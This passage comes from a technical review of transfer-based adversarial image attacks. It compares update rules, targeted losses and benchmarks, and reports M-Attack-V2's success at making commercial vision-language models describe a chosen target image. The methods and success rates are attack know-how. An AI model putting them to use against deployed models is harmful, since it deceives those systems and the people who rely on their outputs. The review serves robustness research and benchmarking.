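MBA, which clearly performed best, combines models by simply averaging their losses. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MBA, instead changes where the surrogates come from. MBA approximates the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over a model's possible weights given the training data, with a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of one trained network. At each step, the attack draws new sets of weights from this distribution and updates the perturbation to increase the average loss of the resulting networks, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of surrogates.

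Random changes to the weights can make a network perform poorly, so MBA first fine-tunes the original. This fine-tuning lowers the training loss at the nearby weights where it is highest, using the same finite-difference shortcut as PGN. SWAG, a further refinement, estimates the shape of the weight distribution from the weights visited during training.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 measures the effect of each part. With ResNet-18 as the base network and a perturbation budget of 4/255, I-FGSM had an average success rate of 43.1% on six victim models. Sampling weights without fine-tuning raised this to 57.4%, fine-tuning to 79.0% and SWAG to 83.4%. The largest gain came from fine-tuning the surrogate, which is separate from the update rule and requires training data and additional computation before the attack starts. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023)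 extends the method by altering the inputs to the sampled models as well.

It is unclear how many base networks MBA used in the benchmark. The table's caption lists four surrogates for every attack, but Ghost Networks, which creates variants of a network by random dropout, fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time and Inception-v3 only 51.6%. This gap suggests that Ghost Networks used ResNet-50 as its only base network. Li and colleagues also built MBA on a single network, so it may have beaten the other ensembles with fewer base networks.

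In the AdaEA paper, choosing better surrogates also helped more than choosing better weights. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging over three convolutional surrogates fooled transformers 10.8% of the time. AdaEA's weighting raised this to 13.6%, while keeping the plain average but adding one small vision transformer raised it to 22.5%.

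## Do the same updates work for targeted attacks and for vision-language models?

A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim model predicts one particular wrong label, and it fails far more often than the attacks described so far, which succeed with any wrong label. Few experiments test whether momentum or gradient averaging helps targeted attacks, because most work on targeted transfer changes the loss, the image or the surrogate instead. The most direct tests use vision-language models, which describe pictures in words. In those tests, averaging seems to help, while the results for momentum are mixed.

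### One label instead of any other

Suppose a victim model gives the true label a logit of 10, the nearest rival 8 and the attacker's chosen label 2. A perturbation that lowers the true label's logit by 3 makes the model choose the rival, so an untargeted attack succeeds. A targeted attack must also raise the chosen label's logit by more than 6 to get past the rival. It therefore needs the surrogate's gradient to work for one specific label, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed through whichever rival happens to be close on the victim.

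The way researchers count successes widens the gap. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all fool the adversarially trained victim model between 39.7% and 40.6% of the time. Attacks of such different strength are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so most of these successes are probably images that the model misclassifies even without an attack. Untargeted scores include these errors, but targeted scores exclude nearly all of them because an accidental error seldom lands on the chosen label.

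### The shrinking gradient

A targeted attack usually lowers the cross-entropy loss J = −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability that the surrogate gives to the target label. The derivative with respect to the target's logit zₜ is

∂J/∂zₜ = pₜ − 1.

The gradient is −0.5 at pₜ = 0.5 and −0.01 at pₜ = 0.99, so its magnitude shrinks by a factor of 50 as the targeted attack succeeds on the surrogate. In an untargeted attack, the gradient grows as the attack succeeds.

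The usual argument is that old momentum then dominates the update. If an attack sums raw gradients with μ = 1 and takes five steps near pₜ = 0.5, it would need 250 opposing steps near pₜ = 0.99 to cancel them, other things being equal. The perturbation would be practically fixed long before the attack ended.

MI-FGSM normalizes each gradient first, though, so five late gradients can cancel five early ones. The full gradient with respect to the image shows what normalization removes:

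∇J = −(1 − pₜ) · (∇zₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ∇zⱼ), with wⱼ = pⱼ/(1 − pₜ) for every other label j.

The gradient shrinks only because of the factor 1 − pₜ, which normalization cancels. Taking the sign also cancels it, so plain I-FGSM isn't affected either. The remaining direction raises the target class's score relative to the other classes, each weighted by its current probability.

The shrinkage can still matter when an attack averages gradients over several altered copies of the image before normalizing, because copies that already reach the target get little weight. In single-precision arithmetic, pₜ also rounds to exactly 1 once the target leads by about 17 logits, and the term for the target's logit disappears.

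### Two ways to replace the loss

Li, Deng and colleagues responded in 2020 with a loss called Po+Trip, which uses the Poincaré distance to measure how far the surrogate's output is from the target label. This distance applies to points inside a ball of radius 1. As a point moves outwards along a radius, the Poincaré distance it travels grows at a rate of 2/(1 − r²), where r is the ordinary distance from the centre. This rate is 2.7 at r = 0.5 and about 100 at r = 0.99. A label written as a vector with a single 1 lies on the edge of the ball, so the gradient tends to grow as the output approaches the target, whereas the cross-entropy gradient shrinks.

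The second part of Po+Trip is a triplet loss, which pushes the angle between the logits and the target label to be smaller than the angle between the logits and the true label. Cross-entropy for the target doesn't single out the true label.

In 2021, Zhao, Liu and Larson proposed a simpler method, the logit attack, which minimizes −zₜ over hundreds of iterations. The derivative of this loss with respect to zₜ is always −1, and the image gradient is −∇zₜ, without the terms for other classes that appear in the cross-entropy gradient. Normalization already removes differences in gradient size, so this change in direction probably accounts for more of the difference from cross-entropy than the constant derivative does.

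*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) compared the three losses on 50 adversarial examples made with ResNet-50. The target's logit and its lead over other labels rose quickly in the first few iterations with cross-entropy and Po+Trip, but kept rising with the logit loss, whose examples transferred much better to VGG-16. The logit loss also substantially raised the logits of other wrong labels, as expected, since it ignores them.

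The same paper proposed keeping cross-entropy but recalibrating the logits. One version divides the logits by a constant called a temperature. With two labels and a lead of 4.6, pₜ is 0.99. Dividing by 5 reduces the lead to 0.92 and pₜ to about 0.72, so the derivative with respect to the original logit is −0.057 instead of −0.01. With many labels, dividing also spreads the weights wⱼ over more rivals, and normalization doesn't undo that. A second version bases the divisor on the gap between the two highest logits, and a third uses the angle between the image's features and the weights of the last layer.

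*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) notes that choosing among three calibrations for each new surrogate is inconvenient. It instead normalizes the logits as if they followed a Gaussian distribution, and reports higher targeted success than with the logit loss.

### Targeted attacks in the 2026 benchmark

For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues used 300 iterations and the usual budget of 16/255, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table shows the percentage of examples that each model classified as the target label. The averages over 12 victims are calculated from the individual results. The last column is the benchmark's own average, which includes the surrogate.

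| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | 12 victims | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| Logit loss | 57.2 | 22.8 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 14.8 |
| Logit margin | 56.5 | 21.9 | 1.6 | 11.0 | 14.5 |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1 | 54.2 | 21.6 | 32.4 | 37.7 |
| Everywhere attack | 99.8 | 64.2 | 23.0 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 80.5 | 41.5 | 53.0 | 56.6 |

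Po+Trip always reaches the target class on the surrogate but almost never does on ViT. The logit loss fails on 43% of images on the surrogate, yet it transfers more than twice as well. These failures may occur because raising the target's logit isn't enough if the logits of other wrong labels rise too. The margin-based recalibration makes no difference here.

The bigger gains come from changing the surrogate's input or features rather than the loss. Clean feature mixup combines the surrogate's internal features for the adversarial image with features from random unaltered images, so the perturbation must work despite this interference. The everywhere attack divides the image into small regions and assembles them into the surrogate's input, so that the attack covers more of the regions a model might use. L2T transforms the whole image and was designed for untargeted attacks, but it has the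 highest average. This contradicts the review's conclusion that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally do better.

Most defences stop targeted attacks almost completely. The logit loss and clean feature mixup both score below 1% against adversarial training, randomized smoothing, NRP and DiffPure. Against the denoising defence HGD, the logit loss scores 32.6% and mixup 54.2%. The table may have mixed targeted and untargeted scores for OPS, a transformation attack. Its scores of 36% to 49% on the other four defences look like those of untargeted attacks, and it reaches only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16.

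Adding surrogates does not guarantee targeted transfer. Plain averaging over an ensemble has an overall targeted success rate of 26.2%, compared with 9.6% for SVRE. If the surrogates were the same four as in the untargeted tests, nearly all of averaging's successes were against the surrogates themselves. On the other nine models, SVRE does better, succeeding 3.9% of the time compared with 0.3% for averaging.

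The benchmark doesn't separately compare update rules such as MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM on targeted attacks. The closest case is IDAA, which adapts the step size by region using a history of squared gradients, somewhat like Adam. It averages 8.7%, but it also mixes parts of different adversarial images, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive step size.

### How unstable are the gradients in vision-language attacks?

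A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input, and can caption the picture or answer questions about it. In the targeted attacks tested on these models, the attacker alters a picture so that the model describes a different one, the target. The surrogates are usually image encoders such as CLIP's, which turn a picture into a vector called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, so the attacker tries to bring the altered picture's embedding close to the target's.

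At every step, M-Attack compares one random crop of the source image with one random crop of the target image. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, compared its gradients from consecutive steps in the region where the source crops overlapped. The cosine similarity, averaged over 200 runs, was close to zero. Even with the target crop held fixed, the similarity between the gradients of two source crops fell below 0.1 once their overlap was less than 80% of the total area they covered.

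They attribute this mainly to the fixed grid of patches in vision transformers. A small shift puts different pixels into every patch and changes how the network relates the patches to each other. In their illustrations, the gradient pattern of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, stayed much the same when the crops overlapped. Moving the target crop adds to the instability because it changes the target embedding.

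M-Attack-V2 averages gradients over ten source crops per step. It makes mild changes to the target image and two similar images from a database, instead of heavily cropping the target. It also uses Adam-style momentum and a new set of four CLIP encoders with different patch sizes. The full method raises the similarity between consecutive gradients to about 0.2.

Averaging alone could produce that rise. If single-crop gradients have equal length and any two have cosine s, two separate averages of K such gradients have cosine

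K · s / (1 + (K − 1) · s).

For K = 10, s = 0.024 is enough to give 0.2, even though a cosine of 0.024 would look like zero in a plot. This fits the simple account of momentum given earlier, in which a weak shared component adds up while the rest partly cancels. The measurement covers only the surrogates' gradients, so it doesn't show that the shared component also works on a victim model.

### What averaging and momentum add

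The paper first appeared in February 2026, and a later revision tests newer commercial models. The main experiment used 100 image pairs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each description matched the target image, which is a looser standard than requiring one exact label out of a thousand.

M-Attack succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 40% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. M-Attack-V2 raised these rates to 60%, 61% and 97%. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell to 53% on Astra and 52% on Sol, compared with 28% and 26% for M-Attack. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded no more than 20% of the time on any GPT-6 model tested.

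The new surrogates don't explain the whole advantage. When Zhao and colleagues ran their method on the same five surrogates that MPCAttack uses, it led MPCAttack by 26 points on Astra and 24 on Sol. Both attacks reached 98% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

To separate the parts of the method, they removed them in turn. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Version | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
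| Complete | 58 | 68 |
| Without averaging over crops | 44 | 57 |
| Without averaging or the new treatment of the target | 32 | 49 |
| Without momentum | 46 | 70 |

Removing the averaging lowers success on both models, while removing momentum lowers it only on Luna. But the complete method's scores elsewhere in the same paper, 76% on Luna and 60% on Astra, differ from its scores in this ablation, and the paper doesn't explain why. With 100 pairs, each success rate has a standard error of about 5 points. Only removing both the averaging and the new treatment of the target lowers success by more than the unexplained difference on both models.

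Other tests support averaging more than momentum. Raising the number of crops from 5 to 40 increased success from 62% to 70% on Astra and from 60% to 70% on Sol. A comparison of update rules on older models kept the averaging and varied the step:

| Update | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the current gradient | 98 | 46 | 90 |
| MI-FGSM | 96 | 57 | 87 |
| Adam | 99 | 67 | 97 |

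MI-FGSM gains 11 points over the plain sign step on Claude 3.7 but loses 2 or 3 on the other two models. On image classifiers, momentum roughly doubled I-FGSM's success. The number of steps may explain part of this difference. Ten steps of ε/T add up to exactly the budget, whereas the 300 steps of 1.275 used here add up to 24 times the budget. The perturbation can therefore build up along whatever direction the gradients share, even without momentum.

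The averaging also adds computation to each step. M-Attack-V2 does better in 100 steps than M-Attack does in 500, but at ten crops per step it processes 1,000 source crops instead of 500. Zhao and colleagues report only 9.4% more running time than M-Attack, but they measured it with two crops per step. By their formula, the standard ten crops need five times as much computation as two, although processing crops in batches reduces the difference in running time.

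### When the caption changes too

Other work attacks retrieval, in which a model finds the caption for a picture or the picture for a caption. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied untargeted attacks that change both the picture and one word of the caption. The perturbation budget for the picture is 2/255, an eighth of the usual one. An attack succeeds if a match that originally ranked first no longer does.

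Their method, SimVLA, updates the picture with an optimizer that combines momentum with a search for flat regions of the loss. They also tested it with plain PGD, keeping everything else the same. The surrogate was ALBEF, a vision-language model. The table gives success rates on the task of finding the right caption among 5,000.

| Picture update | CLIP with a vision transformer | CLIP with a convolutional network | TCL |
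|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 50.7 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Momentum and flatness | 52.5 | 56.7 | 63.7 |

The gains are 2 to 4 points, but adding the same optimizer to an older attack, DRA, lowered its success on the transformer version of CLIP from 36.7% to 35.5%. How the attack chose which word to replace mattered more. SimVLA's success on that model fell from 52.5% to 41.6% when Ren and colleagues chose the word from the caption alone instead of comparing it with the picture.

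Perturbing the image adds little to the success rate of these attacks, which limits how much a better optimizer can help. On the transformer version of CLIP, a simple attack on the caption alone succeeds 29.2% of the time, and attacking the image as well raises this to only 29.8%. On TCL, attacking the image adds more, raising success from 12.8% to 18.6%, and the change of optimizer also helped most on this model.

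## How large are the gains when the methods are compared under equal conditions?

On the largest common benchmark, momentum raises I-FGSM's average success on unseen models from 21.7% to 33.1% without extra gradient evaluations. The best update rule reaches 75.7%, but it computes many more gradients per image. When the attacks also transform the image, the differences between update rules shrink, and some disappear.

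### One surrogate, thirteen models

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs more than a hundred published attacks in one code library, TransferAttack. The standard test uses 1,000 ImageNet images resized to 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. It tests the resulting adversarial examples on eight standard models and five defences. The standard models are four convolutional networks (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The defences are an adversarially trained network, HGD, NRP, DiffPure and randomized smoothing.

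The table gives untargeted success rates in percent. The first column of figures is the benchmark's own average, and the others are calculated from its individual results.

| Attack | All 13 models | 12 victims | 7 undefended victims | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 21.7 | 19.6 | 24.6 |
| FGSM | 30.3 | 28.7 | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| NI-FGSM | 40.0 | 35.0 | 37.6 | 31.4 |
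| VMI-FGSM | 52.7 | 48.8 | 54.6 | 40.8 |
| RAP | 53.6 | 49.8 | 58.4 | 37.6 |
| EMI-FGSM | 54.7 | 50.9 | 58.3 | 40.6 |
| GRA | 67.9 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 56.6 |
| PGN | 70.6 | 68.2 | 75.7 | 57.8 |
| MEF | 77.5 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 60.3 |

The benchmark's averages include results on the surrogate, ResNet-50, which don't measure transfer. This favors I-FGSM, which fools ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for FGSM. When the surrogate is excluded, FGSM's lead over I-FGSM grows from 2.6 points to 7.0.

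The choice of victim models also affects the ranking. RAP and EMI-FGSM rank above VMI-FGSM only because they score 12 to 14 points higher on the three convolutional victims. VMI-FGSM has a higher average than either on the transformers and on the defences, so a benchmark with fewer convolutional networks could reverse the order. A lead of one or two points on a single model is also weak evidence, because a success rate measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of up to 1.6 points.

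The benchmark's first author, Xiaosen Wang, also led the work on VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM, and its second author, Zhijin Ge, led the work on PGN, which came second among the update rules. Researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own methods, so independent tests are valuable. This overlap doesn't show that the tests were unfair, and anyone can check the public code.

### Errors that no attack caused

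The benchmark's formula for the success rate counts an attack as successful whenever the model gives the wrong label, even if the model also misclassified the original image. The benchmark's glossary, however, defines a clean image as one that the models classify correctly.

The problem is worst for the adversarially trained model. The 27 gradient-based attacks score between 39.7% and 49.7% on it, with I-FGSM, which hardly transfers to defended models, the lowest and GRA the highest. ADA, a different kind of attack, scores only 38.4%. If attacks don't correct errors on balance, the model's error rate on clean images is at most 38.4%. If it is exactly 38.4%, I-FGSM would fool only 2% of the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, and GRA would fool 18%. GRA would then be almost nine times as effective as I-FGSM, although its reported score is only a quarter higher.

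Randomized smoothing probably has a similar floor, since no untargeted gradient-based attack scores below 26.2% on it. Together, the two floors could add about 5 points to every attack's average over the 13 models. This would affect the differences between the attacks' averages much less than the ratios between them.

Tao and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8/255. NCS succeeded three times as often as I-FGSM on the undefended Inception-v3, but against an adversarially trained defence its success rate was 35.8%, compared with 32.1% for I-FGSM.

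*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) removes these floors by using 5,000 images that all ten of its main models classify correctly, so the alteration caused any error on an altered image. Its benchmark, TA-Bench, uses each model in turn as the surrogate and the other nine as victims, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It reports the victims' accuracy, which for these images is 100% minus the success rate. I-FGSM's average success rate was only 8.4%.

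### The cost of each point

Most attacks in the 2026 benchmark take the same number of steps, but the amount of computation per step varies widely. The next table shows how many gradient evaluations six of the attacks need for ten steps, calculated from their standard settings.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Gradients per image | Success on 12 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 10 | 33.1 |
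| NI-FGSM | 1 | 10 | 35.0 |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 110 | 50.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 210 | 48.8 |
| GRA | 21 | 210 | 65.4 |
| PGN | 40 | 400 | 68.2 |

GRA scores almost 17 points more than VMI-FGSM with the same number of gradients, probably largely because it samples a wider neighbourhood. PGN scores 3 points more than GRA but needs nearly twice as many gradients. MEF, which reuses old gradients, seems more efficient. It beats PGN by more than 7 points, and it needs about 200 gradients per image if it draws 20 neighbours per step, as its predecessor NCS does.

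RAP's computation in the benchmark is harder to estimate. Its inner search usually begins only after 100 steps, so in a ten-step run RAP would be no different from the attack it builds on. But it fooled VGG-16 87.8% of the time, 30 percentage points more than MI-FGSM, so it must have run for more steps or started the inner search earlier.

Wang and colleagues observe that several later attacks, such as AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, fail to beat VMI-FGSM, and take this as a sign that the original papers made unfair comparisons. But this comparison is also unfair, because both attacks compute ten gradients per image and VMI-FGSM computes 210. AI-FGTM also isn't a later attack, since its paper appeared in 2020 and the one on VMI-FGSM in 2021. A better example is MIG, which needs 200 gradients for ten steps at its standard setting and averages 43.6% on the 12 victims, 5 points below VMI-FGSM. The review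 recommends that future papers report how much computation attacks use, but its own tables omit this.

On a single graphics processor, Tao and colleagues measured running times of 20.7 seconds for I-FGSM, 20.9 for MI-FGSM, 23.8 for AdaMI and 288.4 for NCS, each with ten steps. NCS also used 5.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 3.2 for MI-FGSM. It took about 14 times as long as MI-FGSM to compute about 20 times as many gradients, presumably because loading and saving images takes the same time for both. If the times cover the paper's full set of 1,000 images, NCS needs less than a third of a second per image, which is little for an attacker with only a few images to alter. The extra computation matters more when judging whether an update rule is better or just uses more gradients.

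TA-Bench compared variance tuning with plain averaging over noisy copies of the image, allowing both 20 gradient computations per step. Plain averaging transferred better on average. The result was the same for IR and TAIG, two other attacks that average over altered images. Li and colleagues concluded that altering the image and averaging might matter more than the mechanisms the attacks' inventors had proposed.

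This agrees with the algebra of VMI-FGSM, whose accumulator is nearly a sum of neighbourhood averages. The agreement depends on momentum, because without it the outdated correction from the previous step doesn't cancel, which would put variance tuning at a disadvantage. How an attack uses its 20 gradients can still matter. For the same amount of computation, the attack by Niu and colleagues transfers much better when the previous gradient guides the sampling than when the directions are random.

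### What happens when the attack also transforms the image?

Input transformation attacks resize, shift or otherwise alter the image before computing the gradient on the surrogate. One of them, OPS, combines many transformations with random perturbations and has the highest average in the untargeted benchmark, 91.2%. Excluding the surrogate, OPS averages 90.4%, almost 15 points more than MEF. It scores 88.9% on DiffPure, compared with 44.3% for MEF.

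The median score over all 13 models is 67.8% for the 19 transformation attacks and 44.7% for the 27 gradient-based ones. Most of the transformation attacks already use MI-FGSM as their update, so this gap doesn't show that attackers should choose transformations over better updates. One gradient-based attack, MEF, also beats every transformation attack except OPS. Wang and colleagues advise against comparing categories, since an attacker can use both, but they don't test combinations.

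Transformations can add very little computation. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image once per step, so it needs the same ten gradients as MI-FGSM. Its attack success rate averages 45.6% on the 12 victim models, 12 points above MI-FGSM and only 3 below VMI-FGSM, which uses 21 times as many gradients.

An average can also hide large changes in opposite directions. TIM smooths the gradient, which approximates averaging over shifted copies of the image. It averages 38.8% success over all 13 models, close to MI-FGSM's 38.3%. But it raises success on DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3% and lowers it on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%.

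Tao and colleagues tested attacks that combine transformations with a stronger update. TI and DI are the transformations used in TIM and DIM. SI averages over darker copies of the image, and Admix mixes in small amounts of other images. The table gives averages over seven undefended victims, calculated from the individual results. The surrogate is ResNet-34, and the budget is 8/255.

| Update | No transformation | TI | DI | SI | Admix |
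|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 29.2 | 27.3 | 41.9 | 37.4 | 46.1 |
| NCS | 52.3 | 37.3 | 51.8 | 52.3 | 52.9 |

DI, SI and Admix add 8 to 17 points to MI-FGSM and almost nothing to NCS. NCS leads MI-FGSM by 23 points without a transformation but by only 7 with Admix. Transformations and neighbourhood sampling both supply gradients from altered versions of the image, so adding one to an attack that already uses the other may help little. The gain from AdaMI's adaptive steps over MI-FGSM also shrinks, from 2.1 points without a transformation to 0.8 with Admix.

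The scores for NCS with SI differ from those for NCS alone by at most 0.2 points on six of the seven victims and by 0.7 on the seventh. Averaging over darker copies should change the results more than that, so the transformation may not have worked properly in that run. The table also covers only undefended models. When Wang and He combined variance tuning with several transformations, it helped much more against adversarially trained victims than against ordinary ones, so a better update may still help against defences.

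TA-Bench searched more widely for good combinations. It used only one altered copy of the image per step, so every combination cost the same. The best one adds noise, drops patches of the perturbation, and resizes and shifts the image. Averaged over the ten surrogates, it achieved these success rates with three different updates:

- MI-FGSM: 57.54%
- NI-FGSM: 57.55%
- look-ahead along the previous gradient: 57.58%

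Both kinds of look-ahead clearly beat MI-FGSM on ordinary victims without transformations, but with transformations the three updates are within 0.04 points of each other. This suggests that look-ahead doesn't improve an attack that already varies the image enough.

Adding more transformations usually helped, but adding SI to the best combination lowered its success to 56.9%, and adding Admix lowered it to 55.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that the images had become too unlike those the surrogate was trained on. They kept each transformation's default settings, so better tuning might change this.

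A large gain over a weak baseline can disappear when the same method is added to a stronger attack. In TA-Bench, NAA, which attacks the surrogate's internal features, raised I-FGSM's average success by 19 points, from 8.4% to 27.4%. But when NAA was added to the best combination of transformations and momentum, average success went from 57.6% to 57.4%.

### Ten steps or a hundred?

TA-Bench ran every attack for 100 steps, while most tests of image classifiers use ten, and the extra steps may also have narrowed the gaps between update methods. The step sizes in TA-Bench add up to 100, more than 12 times the perturbation budget of 8, so the perturbation can build up even without momentum, as in the 300-step attacks on vision-language models.

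The number of steps also determines how many altered images an attack uses. DIM computes the gradient for one randomly resized copy per step, so it uses ten copies over ten steps and would use 200 over 200 steps, with momentum combining their gradients. A ten-step benchmark therefore favours attacks that average many copies within each step. A fairer test would give every attack the same total number of gradients and tune how each attack divides them between steps and copies per step. The step size would also need tuning, since MI-FGSM transfers less well when it takes more and smaller steps.

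*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) provides more evidence that settings affect the rankings. It tested 23 attacks against 11 defences, including the commercial Google Cloud Vision service, and attributes misleading earlier conclusions partly to unfair settings within each category of attack. With fairer settings, the early attack DI outperformed all later similar attacks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues published the first version in 2023 as *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples*, more than two years before the 2026 benchmark.

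In that benchmark, however, DI (listed as DIM) scores lower than 13 of the other 18 transformation attacks. The number of copies per step probably explains much of the disagreement. DEM, which uses the same kind of resizing but averages over several copies, scores 68.1% over all 13 models, compared with 49.6% for DIM. If DIM uses one copy and the other attacks use several, their scores can't show whether the newer transformations are better.

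### Equal budgets do not look equally altered

Two attacks with the same limit on how much each pixel may change can still produce images that look quite different. Tao and colleagues compared the altered images with the originals using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures differences in the mean and spread of features extracted by a neural network. A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike. The table shows each attack's FID and its average success against seven victim models, including two adversarially trained ones, all at a budget of 8/255.

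| Attack | FID | Success on seven victims |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| PGN | 56.4 | 48.4 |
| NCS | 60.7 | 52.4 |
| RAP | 68.0 | 38.4 |
| ANDA | 78.8 | 50.0 |

MI-FGSM has more than twice the FID of I-FGSM, and NCS has twice that of MI-FGSM. Stronger attacks generally change the images more by this measure, but not always. PGN transfers 10 points better than RAP with a lower FID, and NCS transfers slightly better than ANDA with a much lower one.

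FID is an awkward measure of how visible these attacks are. Its features come from an Inception network trained to classify images, and the attacks are designed to mislead such networks. An attack that transfers well to Inception could strongly disturb these features without looking worse to a person. FID and success may therefore be correlated partly because both reflect transfer.

Testing with people avoids this circularity. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* combines a user study with several image-quality measures and reports "dramatically different" visibility for attacks with the same limit on the perturbation. An attacker who needs an unnoticeable change may therefore prefer a different update from one who only has to stay within ε. The 2026 benchmark reports only success rates, so its ranking applies only to an attacker who doesn't care how visible the change is within that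 limit.

### The same name can mean a different model

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of update. In TA-Bench, the best combination of transformations and look-ahead succeeded 67.3% of the time with the vision transformer ViT-B as the surrogate, 64.3% with ResNet-50 and 41.4% with Inception-v3. Inception-v3, the surrogate in many of the original papers, was the worst of the ten surrogates. Low success rates in those papers may therefore be due as much to the surrogate as to the attack.

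Attack success can differ between surrogate models that share an architecture but were trained differently, such as ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B. When Li and colleagues added SE, an attack on vision transformers that treats parts of one network as an ensemble, average success was 64.1% with ViT-B as the surrogate, 75.3% with BEiT-B and 81.4% with DeiT-B.

ResNet-50 has the same problem. Torchvision, a widely used software library, offers older and newer sets of weights for its ResNet models. The newer weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and make the models harder to fool. Wang and colleagues recommend using them in future tests. Two papers that both name ResNet-50 may have used different weights. This could be one reason why published scores disagree so much, as in the results Fan and colleagues and Niu and colleagues report for MI-FGSM on a vision transformer.

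Most evaluations also use only undefended surrogates, although an attacker can train or download a defended one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studies this choice as a game in which the attacker's payoff is the victim's expected loss of accuracy. Letting the attacker choose between defended and undefended surrogates raised this loss by 12.58 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. The paper gives these increases as factors of 3.73 and 2.15, which implies that the loss rose from about 4.6 to 17.2 points on CIFAR-10 and from about 3.7 to 7.9 on ImageNet. Tests with only undefended surrogates can therefore make defences look safer than they are.

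### Between the attack and the victim

A real victim model usually processes an image before classifying it. A standard ResNet-50, for example, resizes the image and then crops its edges. Many evaluations skip these steps. Li and colleagues found that I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 13.8% without the victims' usual processing and 12.2% with it.

Saving adversarial examples as image files can also weaken an attack, because the computation can produce fractional pixel values, while ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving the examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, so it should change little with the usual budget of 16. If the original pixel values are whole numbers, ten steps of 1.6 leave each pixel at most 0.4 from the nearest whole number. Rounding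 could matter more for attacks with budgets of 1 or 2.

JPG is more likely to affect the results because it discards fine detail to reduce file size. In tests by Tao and colleagues, a defence based on JPG compression still misclassified 84.8% of NCS's examples but only 30.9% of I-FGSM's. Reported gains for the same update may therefore differ between papers that used different image formats.

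## Why does the choice of update on one model affect success on another?

None of these updates uses information about the victim, yet some transfer much better than others. Besides flat maxima, researchers have offered three explanations: overfitting to the surrogate (the most common), how well the perturbation lines up with the victim's gradient, and how much the altered pixels depend on one another. Each fits some experimental results, but none predicts which of two updates will transfer better to a given victim.

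### The surrogate as training data

Lin and colleagues extend Dong and colleagues' comparison between crafting an adversarial example and training a model, in which the surrogate is the training data and the victims are the test data. The adversarial image corresponds to the model's weights, because the optimizer changes it. Lin and colleagues conclude that whatever helps a trained model generalize should also help an attack transfer, and they name two ways to do this, using a better optimizer and using more data.

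Adding surrogate models to an attack is like adding data when training a model. Lin and colleagues create extra surrogates from a single network, a method they call model augmentation. They call a transformation T "loss-preserving" if it leaves the loss nearly unchanged, J(T(x), y) ≈ J(x, y), for any image x with label y. They then treat the network applied to T(x) as a new model. To justify using darker copies of an image, they multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 photographs by factors from 0.1 to 2.0. The average loss of four networks stayed stable for factors from 0.1 to 1.3.

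The copies help only because their gradients differ. If T preserved the loss exactly for every image, J(T(x), y) and J(x, y) would be the same function of x and have the same gradient, so averaging over copies would change nothing. Preserving the loss therefore can't be the reason the copies help. The brightness test measured only losses, and its range didn't include the darkest of the five copies, which has 1/16 of the original brightness.

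Several results fit the analogy between crafting an adversarial example and training a model. Using extra surrogates and averaging over altered copies of the input both improve transfer, while running too many I-FGSM steps harms it. The analogy gives weaker support for using a better optimizer, because in training a faster optimizer mainly lowers the training loss, which does not fix overfitting.

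The analogy fails on the number of examples. A training set has many, and when they are drawn independently from the same source as the test data, the gap between their average loss and the expected loss on new examples shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. An attack on one surrogate has n = 1 and fits 268,203 pixel values to that single example. Augmented copies of the surrogate add little to n because they all share the same weights. The attack still transfers, though this reasoning predicts that it hardly should, so the surrogate and the victim must have something in common that the analogy doesn't explain.

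### Lining up with the victim's gradient

For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss is approximately

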